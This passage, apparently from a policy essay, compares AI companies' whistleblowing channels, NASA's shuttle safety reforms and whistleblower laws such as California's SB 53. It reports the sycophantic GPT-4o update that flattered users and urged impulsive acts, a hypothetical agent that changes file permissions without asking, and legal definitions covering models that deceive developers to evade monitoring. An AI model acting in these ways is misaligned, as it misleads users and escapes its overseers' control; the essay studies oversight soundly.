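AIWI also praised the new timelines, but the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update appear only in OpenAI's procedure for misconduct, so the engineer couldn't count on either.

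The assessment found several gaps. OpenAI offers employees who disagree with the outcome no appeal and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives, or whether the subject experts come from inside the company. It publishes no data on how well the system performs.

AIWI judged only the written policy, so some of these things may exist in practice. It still warned that well-informed insiders might avoid the channel, especially for concerns about senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

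The lack of an appeal matters more for safety concerns than it might for misconduct, because a safety review depends heavily on the judgement of the experts Compliance consults. If they are wrong, the engineer has no right to a second opinion. Without performance data, outsiders can't tell how many safety concerns Compliance receives each year, or whether any has ever changed a launch. By October, AIWI's Karl Koch was more critical of relying on companies' goodwill. He and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that under voluntary self-policing an AI company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

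While the 2024 policy was still in force, OpenAI had given a more reassuring account of its independence in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. According to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said that its whistleblowing function could start investigations on its own, including into senior management, and bring in outside experts without approval. Those powers would help the engineer if they applied to safety reviews, but OpenAI doesn't class such reviews as formal investigations.

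OpenAI also told the institute that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not involve a breach of any specific policy. That coverage is hard to find in the 2024 text, where the entry on AI safety mentions only violations.

Other companies' policies had many of the same gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it examined, including OpenAI, zero for their appeal processes and zero for measuring how well their systems worked. OpenAI averaged 4.8 out of 10 overall, close to Google's 4.9 and Anthropic's 4.7.

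### When OpenAI overruled its testers

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o despite a concern that employees had raised in ordinary discussion. GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

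OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, checked for dangerous uses and tried the model on a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

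None of them explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. The company had no pre-launch test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, so OpenAI went ahead and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

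OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers.

A formal report probably wouldn't have helped. Under the 2024 policy, then in force, a tester with a concern about a launch would have gone back to the teams responsible for it. Under the 2026 policy, Compliance might well have found that the right people had made the decision, since those people already knew about the testers' unease. It is less clear whether they had enough information. OpenAI recognised only afterwards that neither the automated tests nor the user trial could properly detect sycophancy. An independent expert could have helped by asking what the tests could not detect.

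Still, the testers only had an impression that the model was slightly odd and hadn't identified what was wrong. A company that held back every model that gave someone this impression would release very little, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often such impressions are wrong. OpenAI also reversed its mistake within days. The engineer couldn't rely on a quick reversal, because restoring an earlier version of the agent wouldn't take back a salary list that a stranger had already copied.

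Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models before release.

These are only promises, but they address the weakness in the case better than another hotline would. The testers were heard easily, but they needed a rule that let their objection outweigh good test results. The engineer needs the same rule because her agent has passed every test on the list.

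In a more recent case, employees gave a more specific warning. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told top executives they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

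The Hugging Face breach came months later. The report relies on messages the newspaper saw and on unnamed workers, and it doesn't establish that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But these employees had identified a problem and told people with the authority to fix it. If Compliance had asked whether the right people had enough information, it could reasonably have answered yes, and the tests would have continued as before.

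Ordinary discussion also depends on employees being willing to keep objecting. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, write that staff there had been able to disagree openly, but that they now fear their former colleagues are afraid to speak. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that OpenAI disputes their account and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

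## Dedicated channels that stand apart from the project

The executives who heard the warning about monitoring at OpenAI had the facts and the authority to act on it, but they also had a deadline to meet. People who favour a dedicated channel think this situation is typical and that better discussion won't fix it.

The engineer's manager, for instance, has promised a date and has watched the agent do well for months. When she shows him three exposed folders, he weighs them against that promise and that record, while someone outside the team would consider only the folders.

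An independent office also receives reports from many projects. If two other teams have built agents that change file permissions without asking, neither the engineer nor her manager is likely to know. An office that received all three reports could see that the company's standard tests miss this behavior.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from NASA, which lost two space shuttle crews to faults that engineers had raised concerns about.

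### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to seal them after a freezing night. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had left soot behind the seals. Thiokol recommended in writing that NASA not launch below that temperature.

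NASA's booster managers pushed back hard. A much warmer flight had also shown soot, so they could fairly say the data were inconclusive. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

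The presidential commission that investigated, led by William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final decision had never heard about Thiokol's first recommendation. The managers below them had treated it as something to settle at their own level. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The safety staff at NASA's centres also worked under the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

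The commission asked for a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, and NASA created one that year. In 1987 the agency added the NASA Safety Reporting System, a confidential channel for hazards that staff couldn't get fixed locally. An outside contractor received the reports and removed the sender's name before passing them on. Senders didn't have to show that anybody had broken a rule, so the system is a closer model for the engineer's problem than a fraud hotline is.

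Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The engineers who assessed the strike wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three separate requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. Managers asked whether there was a formal requirement for the images, found none, and dropped the matter. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, called the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible in an email he never sent. He told the board he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven.

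In its August 2003 report, the board observed that the engineers had to prove the wing was unsafe, when NASA's usual rule was that someone had to prove it was safe. They couldn't show it was unsafe without the pictures. The engineer with the exposed folders is in a similar position. Her manager wants proof that three bad runs in a hundred matter, but he won't give her the three weeks she would need to get it.

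The board also found that the 1986 reform had changed the organisation chart without making the safety staff independent. The headquarters office wrote policy, but the shuttle programme still paid for most of the safety work on the shuttle.

### The technical authority

The board therefore asked for an independent technical authority, not just a better way to raise concerns. The authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

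A hotline only works if somebody calls it, and the people who answer usually can't stop a launch. The proposed authority would have been involved from the start and could have stopped one. Foam hitting a wing would have been reported to people whose job was to decide whether it was abnormal, and Rocha wouldn't have had to choose between sending his email and following his chain of command.

NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority by early 2005. The agency's chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to "warrant holders", senior engineers who each answered for one system or specialism. That year Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT modelled the arrangement to see how it might fail. In their simulations, it could keep risk down for years, but it could also become less effective. Much depended on whether other engineers respected the warrant holders.

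By 2007 NASA had replaced the original version with a system in which technical authority runs from headquarters through the directors of its centres to engineers who work alongside the projects. A project manager can't simply overrule one of these engineers, and a dispute between them can go up two separate lines of management, as far as the administrator. The engineers are close enough to a project to understand it, but a centre director also wants the centre's projects to succeed, so the separation is weaker than the one the board asked for.

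It's hard to tell whether any of this made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 missions after Columbia and lost none of them. It had lost two of the first 113, so even with no improvement, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. The agency also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, so any improvement can't be credited to the technical authority alone.

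The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the NASA managers had broken no rules on the night before the launch. Shuttles had been coming back with damaged O-rings for years, and engineers and managers had gradually come to regard the damage as acceptable. If she is right, a safety office staffed by people with the same training and experience might well have accepted it too. The two accidents are strong evidence that warnings go unheeded when the people who receive them are responsible for the schedule, but weaker evidence that an independent recipient would have acted.

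### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic runs a dedicated channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company announced it in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, as a way for employees to report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Commenters asked to see the rules, and one suggested that Anthropic at least show them to an outside auditor, who could then publish an opinion.

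Anthropic published its reporting procedures in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), under that version staff could report anonymously through a service run by NAVEX, an outside company. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own behaviour. Research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models seemed able to use the channel too, though AIWI wanted to clarify the extent of their access.

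Anthropic revised the reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. An employee who isn't sure whether something is a breach can now ask informally, without the question counting as a report. To file a report, an employee can send an email or use the anonymous hotline. The report still goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default, but the employee can choose a different leader to receive it.

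In the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic commits to offering at least one recipient for concerns who is an executive and doesn't report to the officer. If the concern is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must investigate promptly, correct what it finds in proportion to the problem, and keep a record. It also promises to protect the person who raised the concern from retaliation.

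The board gets a quarterly update that covers every report, whether or not the investigation supported it. The officer had more discretion under the framework in force in December 2025, which provided for regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends and left the officer to judge what was substantial. If the company finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must also tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public.

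The informal route is probably the most useful change for an ordinary employee, because accusing colleagues of a breach is a big step and many people would rather ask a question first. However, the duties to investigate, keep a record and inform the board apply to reports. If an employee asks informally, hears that everything is fine and drops the matter, there may be no record for the directors to see, even if the answer was wrong.

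Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times since February, but the February reporting policy still appears to be current. The company's web page for the Responsible Scaling Policy still linked to the reporting policy after an update on 2 December 2026.

### The engineer's report, with and without a broken rule

Suppose the engineer works at Anthropic and her case is otherwise the same. Her agent exposed three folders, it passed every required test, and nobody broke a rule. She loses perhaps a day asking informally whether this might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy. The correct answer is no, because the policy deals with catastrophic risks and a shared salary list isn't one.

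She could file a report anyway. An investigator would ask whether the company had followed its framework, find that it had, and close the case. The next quarterly update might still list the report as unsubstantiated, so the directors could read a line about her agent up to three months after it reached customers.

Anthropic has policies for other kinds of concern, but AIWI noted in December 2025 that the company hadn't published them. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns, even those that might not involve a violation of any specific policy. The engineer may therefore have a proper way to raise her concern about the folders, but outsiders can't see who would receive it or how quickly. OpenAI at least publishes its rules for concerns of this kind.

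Suppose instead that Anthropic had stated in its latest Risk Report that it monitors all of its agents during internal trials, but the engineer's team had switched off the monitoring to save money, without telling anyone. Anthropic commits either to keep using the protections it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures. The team has done neither, so the engineer may have found a breach. She can send her report to an executive who had nothing to do with the launch, and the company has to investigate.

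The customers' files are in the same danger in both versions. She gets an investigation only in the second, and it may not fix the fault. Anthropic could satisfy its framework by switching the monitoring back on and describing the lapse in the next Risk Report, without writing the missing test for file permissions. A sympathetic investigator might notice the folders and call the launch reviewers, but the policy doesn't require it.

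A breach of the rules can also be almost harmless. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the framework and listed several ways it had fallen short of the letter of its rules, such as completing a set of tests three days late. The company judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, and it changed the interval between tests from three months to six. An employee could have used the dedicated channel to report the delay, but not to report the exposed folders.

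What employees can report through the channel also depends on how much Anthropic promises. Since February 2026, the company has set out many of its safety plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic says missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on the company. But missing a goal isn't in itself a breach, so an employee couldn't report the miss alone. They could report that the company had hidden it, because Anthropic has promised to disclose missed goals.

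Companies have reasons to write looser rules. A company that makes rigid promises about a fast-changing technology will end up keeping some that no longer make sense, and testing three days late may be safer if that allows the tests to be done properly. But each time a promise becomes a goal, employees have one less thing they can report through a channel designed for breaches. NASA's reporting system avoided this problem by asking about hazards instead of breaches.

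### A recipient with a stake in the work

According to AIWI, the Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. His predecessor, Sam McCandlish, was also a co-founder and was chief technology officer. Anthropic's July 2026 framework describes the post without naming its holder. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, gives only Kaplan's scientific title, which doesn't show whether he is still the officer.

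Someone in Kaplan's position has advantages as a recipient of concerns. In his article, he weighs whether AI companies should use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to decide when to hold back, so he won't need a technical report explained to him. He also argues that the company must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, so he cares about the risks. His position also gives him power that a compliance office usually lacks.

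That power also creates a conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes the same officer responsible for approving models, interpreting the policy and handling reports that the company broke it. If an employee thinks a model was released in violation of the policy, the complaint goes by default to the person who approved the release and who decides what the relevant rule means. A chief science officer has a further interest in the outcome, because a finding against the model may be a finding against research he helped to lead.

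The rule about the officer's own conduct helps only in the clearest cases. If an employee reports that a team skipped a test, the rule doesn't apply, because the report is about the team. But the officer may have relied on that team's results to approve the model and may not want to hear that they were incomplete. Employees can choose another recipient, but then they have to work out who has a conflict of interest, and a junior employee may not know who approved what.

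The alternative recipients are not very distant either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026) lists Daniela Amodei as both president and chair of the board. As of December 2025, complaints about the officer went to the president. The newer rule requires that they go to a board member, so Anthropic could still send them to her. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, who shares the final decisions with the officer, also sits on the board.

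The board as a whole should be more independent than that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, has the authority to elect a majority of the directors. The co-founders, including Kaplan, will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters once the shares are on sale. The trust comes closest to what the Columbia board had in mind, because its members don't gain from a launch. Anthropic has to brief the trust regularly on its models and their risks, but the framework requires it to send breach reports only to the board.

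None of this shows that any officer has buried a report. A conflict of interest matters even when everyone behaves well, because an employee who expects the officer to be defensive may never write to him. Anthropic could keep the officer's expertise and remove most of the problem by barring anyone who approved a decision from judging a complaint about it. The officer would then explain the decision to whoever was investigating. The company commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had investigated a report promptly without asking whether the conclusion was right.

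### What other companies offer

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI answered the whistleblowing questions in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. All four claimed the same powers to investigate, so by the companies' own accounts, xAI's investigators were as independent as Anthropic's.

The answers differed more on specific questions. Google DeepMind said its policy covered all five kinds of concern on the institute's list, including lawful safety concerns and misleading statements to regulators or the public. It also reported the fastest process, with an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and a final outcome within 90. Staff could go to the board or outside the company if it missed those deadlines. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. It set no deadlines, and the internal recipients it listed were managers,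 lawyers and human resources staff.

Under xAI's rules, the engineer could take the exposed folders only to her own management. Google DeepMind's answers describe something close to what she needs, including a deadline, but that deadline is 90 days and the launch is a week away. Outsiders also can't check the answers against the policy, because they can't read it. Google told the institute that its policy was public and pointed to its code of conduct, but the institute recorded that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy.

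Meta didn't answer the survey questions. Its code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the institute couldn't find a public copy. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer.

The Future of Life Institute published its newest grades in July, in the *AI Safety Index* (2026). They cover governance and accountability as a whole, which includes much more than reporting channels.

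| Company | What the public can read about its channel | Concerns covered, by its own account in 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | All five kinds on the list | B |
| OpenAI | Full policy | All but misleading statements to outsiders | C |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | All five kinds | C- |
| Meta | Code of conduct | No answer | D+ |
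| Alibaba Cloud | Code of ethics | No answer | D- |
| xAI | No policy found | Violations of law only | F |
| Z.ai | No policy found | Skipped the questions | F |
| DeepSeek | No policy found | No answer | F |

Mistral, a French company that the institute added in 2026, also got an F. For companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI, the entries on what they have published date from late 2025, so some may have published more since.

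Google DeepMind claimed the most in its survey answers but came third in the grades, partly because the grades cover other things and the institute relies mostly on public documents. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned the 2026 grades, and only five of the nine companies completed that year's survey. xAI, which had answered in 2025, did not respond. A low grade may therefore mean that a company has a poor channel or that it won't describe the one it has. An employee deciding whether to use the channel faces the same uncertainty unless the company explains the channel better internally.

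### How to judge a channel

Two general standards can be used to compare channels without relying on a company's own claims about their quality. ISO 37002 is a set of guidelines, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2021, for managing reports of wrongdoing in organisations of any size. It is based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection, and divides the work into receiving, assessing and addressing reports, and concluding cases. Because it is only guidance, a company can say it follows ISO 37002 without certification from an auditor.

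The standard defines wrongdoing broadly, to include breaches of law and company policy as well as acts or omissions that create a risk of harm to public health, safety or the public interest. If the company launched while knowing about the engineer's folders, that would arguably qualify. A channel that accepts only reports of breaches of a safety framework is much narrower, although a company could still meet the guidelines by running a second channel for everything else.

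Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, published best-practice principles for internal whistleblowing systems in 2022. They emphasise that an impartial person or department should run the system, free from conflicts of interest and with enough authority and money to follow a report through. Anthropic's default recipient has plenty of authority but is not impartial enough when a report concerns a decision that the officer approved. A compliance office tends to be more impartial but lack authority. The organisation also expects companies to review how well their systems work and publish the results.

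Neither standard covers how to decide whether a fault that occurs in three out of a hundred runs should delay a product, so the company would still need engineers with no stake in the launch.

### The campaign for published policies

Outsiders cannot apply these standards to a policy that a company keeps secret. In July 2025, AIWI launched the Publish Your Policies campaign, which asked AI companies to release their whistleblowing policies. More than 35 people and groups signed, including lawyers, academics and former employees of AI companies. By AIWI's count, four of the six major companies it followed (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) had still not published full policies that December.

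AIWI distinguishes two levels of openness. A company reaches the first by publishing its policy, so that employees and outsiders can see who receives a report and what the company has promised to do with it. It reaches the second by publishing what happens in practice. AIWI suggests figures such as how many reports arrive, how many people report anonymously, how often someone suffers retaliation, and how satisfied the people who reported were with the process.

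The second level would provide information that no policy can. If Anthropic published a count of zero reports for a year, it might mean that the company had kept to its framework or that employees didn't trust the officer. A high share of anonymous reports would suggest distrust more directly. But if a company says that it received two reports and upheld one, colleagues may be able to guess who sent it, so a company with few reports might have to combine several years or give ranges.

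No major AI company had reached the second level when AIWI wrote. Anthropic came closest. It had committed to monitoring its system and to internal and external reviews, and it had shared some information about use of the channel during a review with METR. But it hadn't promised to publish such figures regularly.

Companies have published their policies for different reasons. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that OpenAI released its 2024 policy a few months after a public row over agreements that appeared to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. Anthropic acted without a scandal or pressure from a regulator, which Karl Koch of AIWI welcomed. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, didn't reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish. Koch said that one AI company, which he wouldn't name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over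 the campaign.

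## Outside routes and legal protection

A company can publish a good reporting policy and still ignore the reports. Suppose the engineer shows the exposed folders to her manager and then to Compliance, and both tell her to launch. If she can't report the problem anywhere else, the company can ignore her without consequence and avoid an expensive three-week delay. Even well-meaning executives may be tempted to do so in the week before a launch.

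If she can lawfully take the logs to a regulator, the executives have to consider how their refusal would look to one, and three weeks may start to seem acceptable. She may never need to contact the regulator. This supports the fourth view, that internal channels work only when staff can also go outside. The same argument applies to retaliation, because if a company can quietly punish people for raising concerns, staff will soon stop raising them.

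An employee's threat to report a concern to a regulator puts pressure on a company only if the regulator could act on the report and the employee could make it without losing her job or savings. In 2024, people leaving OpenAI found that they might lose a great deal.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter that followed

OpenAI had been giving departing employees agreements with strict nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. TechRepublic reported that anyone who broke them could allegedly forfeit vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salary. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. On 18 May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive,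 Sam Altman, wrote that he was "embarrassed" by the possibility of taking back vested equity and that the company would change the agreement.

These terms applied to former employees, but they also weakened the position of current ones. An employee who expects to sign away her right to criticise the company when she leaves has little leverage if her manager dismisses a concern.

Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down because of media coverage, and that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. If so, outside attention changed a rule that staff had been unable to change from within. This is only one case, though, and a company can rewrite a contract much more easily than it can delay a product.

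About two weeks later, on 4 June, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). TIME reported that eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

The signers argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signers didn't believe special corporate structures would change this. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

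The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and don't punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
- Give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Support open criticism, and let employees take concerns to those bodies or to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
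- Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In their fourth request, the signers conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. They were asking for a better internal channel and a route outside the company if it failed, not a general right to publish company secrets.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer anonymous hotlines, but by default reports at OpenAI go to its Compliance team and those at Anthropic go to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The signers wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, so that no single recipient could bury a report.

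Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that such letters "alone don't amount to much" without public support. She thought big technology companies were about as likely to accept and enforce the requests as software engineers were to be held accountable the way structural engineers are. Legislators have since written parts of the requests into law, so the outcome depends less on the companies' goodwill than she expected.

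### Where older laws stop

Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, alleging that the company fired him for reporting this. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Somers had told only his employer.

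An older statute, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, still protects some internal reports of securities fraud, but with smaller remedies and a shorter deadline. An employee who wants the best protection therefore has a reason to go to the regulator before telling her company. That is bad for companies that want to hear about problems first. For AI staff, the ruling matters mainly if a company has misled investors, for example about the safety of its models.

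A broader gap in legal protection concerns dangers that break no law. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or internally. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that AI employees already had this protection. A new law would add little unless it also covered dangers that are legal.

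The laws that do cover such dangers apply only to some workers. Federal law protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith, while the federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects only government employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, state laws mostly protect reports of illegality, with New York as the exception. Bullock and Arnold also cite an Illinois statute that protects reports of danger. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body, and conclude that it's unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

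A company's own promises may not protect employees where the law doesn't. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless it does so explicitly, and that the standard terms of US technology jobs usually leave management free to dismiss people. It advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. It also passes on the National Whistleblower Center's advice to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. If many employees took that advice, companies would lose their best chance to fix problems early.

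### What California requires of a channel

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties, including running an anonymous internal channel.

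A California State Assembly committee analysis listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups wanted amendments.

The new protections apply to covered employees, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Someone who tests whether models can help make bioweapons would almost certainly qualify. The engineer probably wouldn't, because she builds office software and nobody has asked her to manage such risks.

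Her concern about shared salary lists is also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk under the act. The act protects a covered employee when she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the act only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

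SB 53 avoids the problem in *Digital Realty* for the employees it covers. An employee who reports to a manager with authority over her, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the reported problem, has the same protection as if she had reported to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. In a retaliation case, she has to show only that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the company's conduct might frighten other employees.

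The act also helps staff outside the covered group, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. A large developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking California law, and Section 1102.5 should protect any employee who reports this, whatever their job.

Covered employees are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, but everyone else's protection depends partly on how much the company has promised.

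The channel must accept anonymous reports from covered employees who believe in good faith that they have found a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Good faith is easier to show than reasonable cause, which the employee needs for protection against retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly founded fear could therefore use the channel and still be unprotected if the company identified and punished her.

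The company must send the employee who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty doesn't apply to an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. However, the exception doesn't expressly forbid the company from showing that person the report, and the act doesn't name anyone to take that person's place.

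The act also doesn't require an independent investigator, a deadline for finishing the investigation or a pause in the launch. A company could send a short email every month saying that the investigation continues. The fines of up to $1 million cover failures such as making false statements or violating a safety framework, but they don't cover running a poor channel.

AIWI compared OpenAI's January 2026 policy with the act and found that the policy met the core requirements of anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and the right to report outside the company, but left out several other duties. Anthropic's published commitments cover some of these duties better, but they apply to a narrower set of concerns.

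| Duty under SB 53 | OpenAI's published policy | Anthropic's published commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anonymous reports | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through a hotline |
| Update the employee every month | An update within 30 days, for misconduct only | A prompt investigation |
| Inform officers and directors every quarter | No explicit commitment | A quarterly board update on every report |
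| Make an exception for accused leaders | No separate process for senior leaders | A board member can receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Cover catastrophic dangers as well as violations | Yes, with any other good-faith safety concern | Breaches of its safety framework |

AIWI also noted that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly commit the company to notifying staff each year of their rights under the act, though it may do so in practice. The policy goes further than the act by letting everyone, not just covered employees, use the anonymous channel. AIWI urged other companies to do the same.

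The gap in Anthropic's published policies is in the last row. The act entitles a covered employee to an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, even when the company has fully followed its framework. Anthropic may provide one in its unpublished policies.

### The rules in Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel and an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. These companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally have three months after that to give feedback. People can go to a public authority without reporting internally first.

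From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has its own reporting channel. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes this channel as the world's first specialised whistleblowing channel for AI.

The EU Whistleblower Directive mostly covers breaches of EU law, so it doesn't protect every report of a lawful risk. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to look for such a risk can itself be a breach.

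The engineer would probably be better off in Dublin than in San Francisco. Salary lists contain personal data, EU law requires companies to build products that keep such data secure, and the EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of data protection rules. She could take the logs to a data protection authority without having to argue that anyone might die.

AIWI found that only the EU appendix of OpenAI's policy promises to seek consent before sharing information about a person's identity. Staff outside the EU can't tell whether they have the same protection.

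### The bill in Congress

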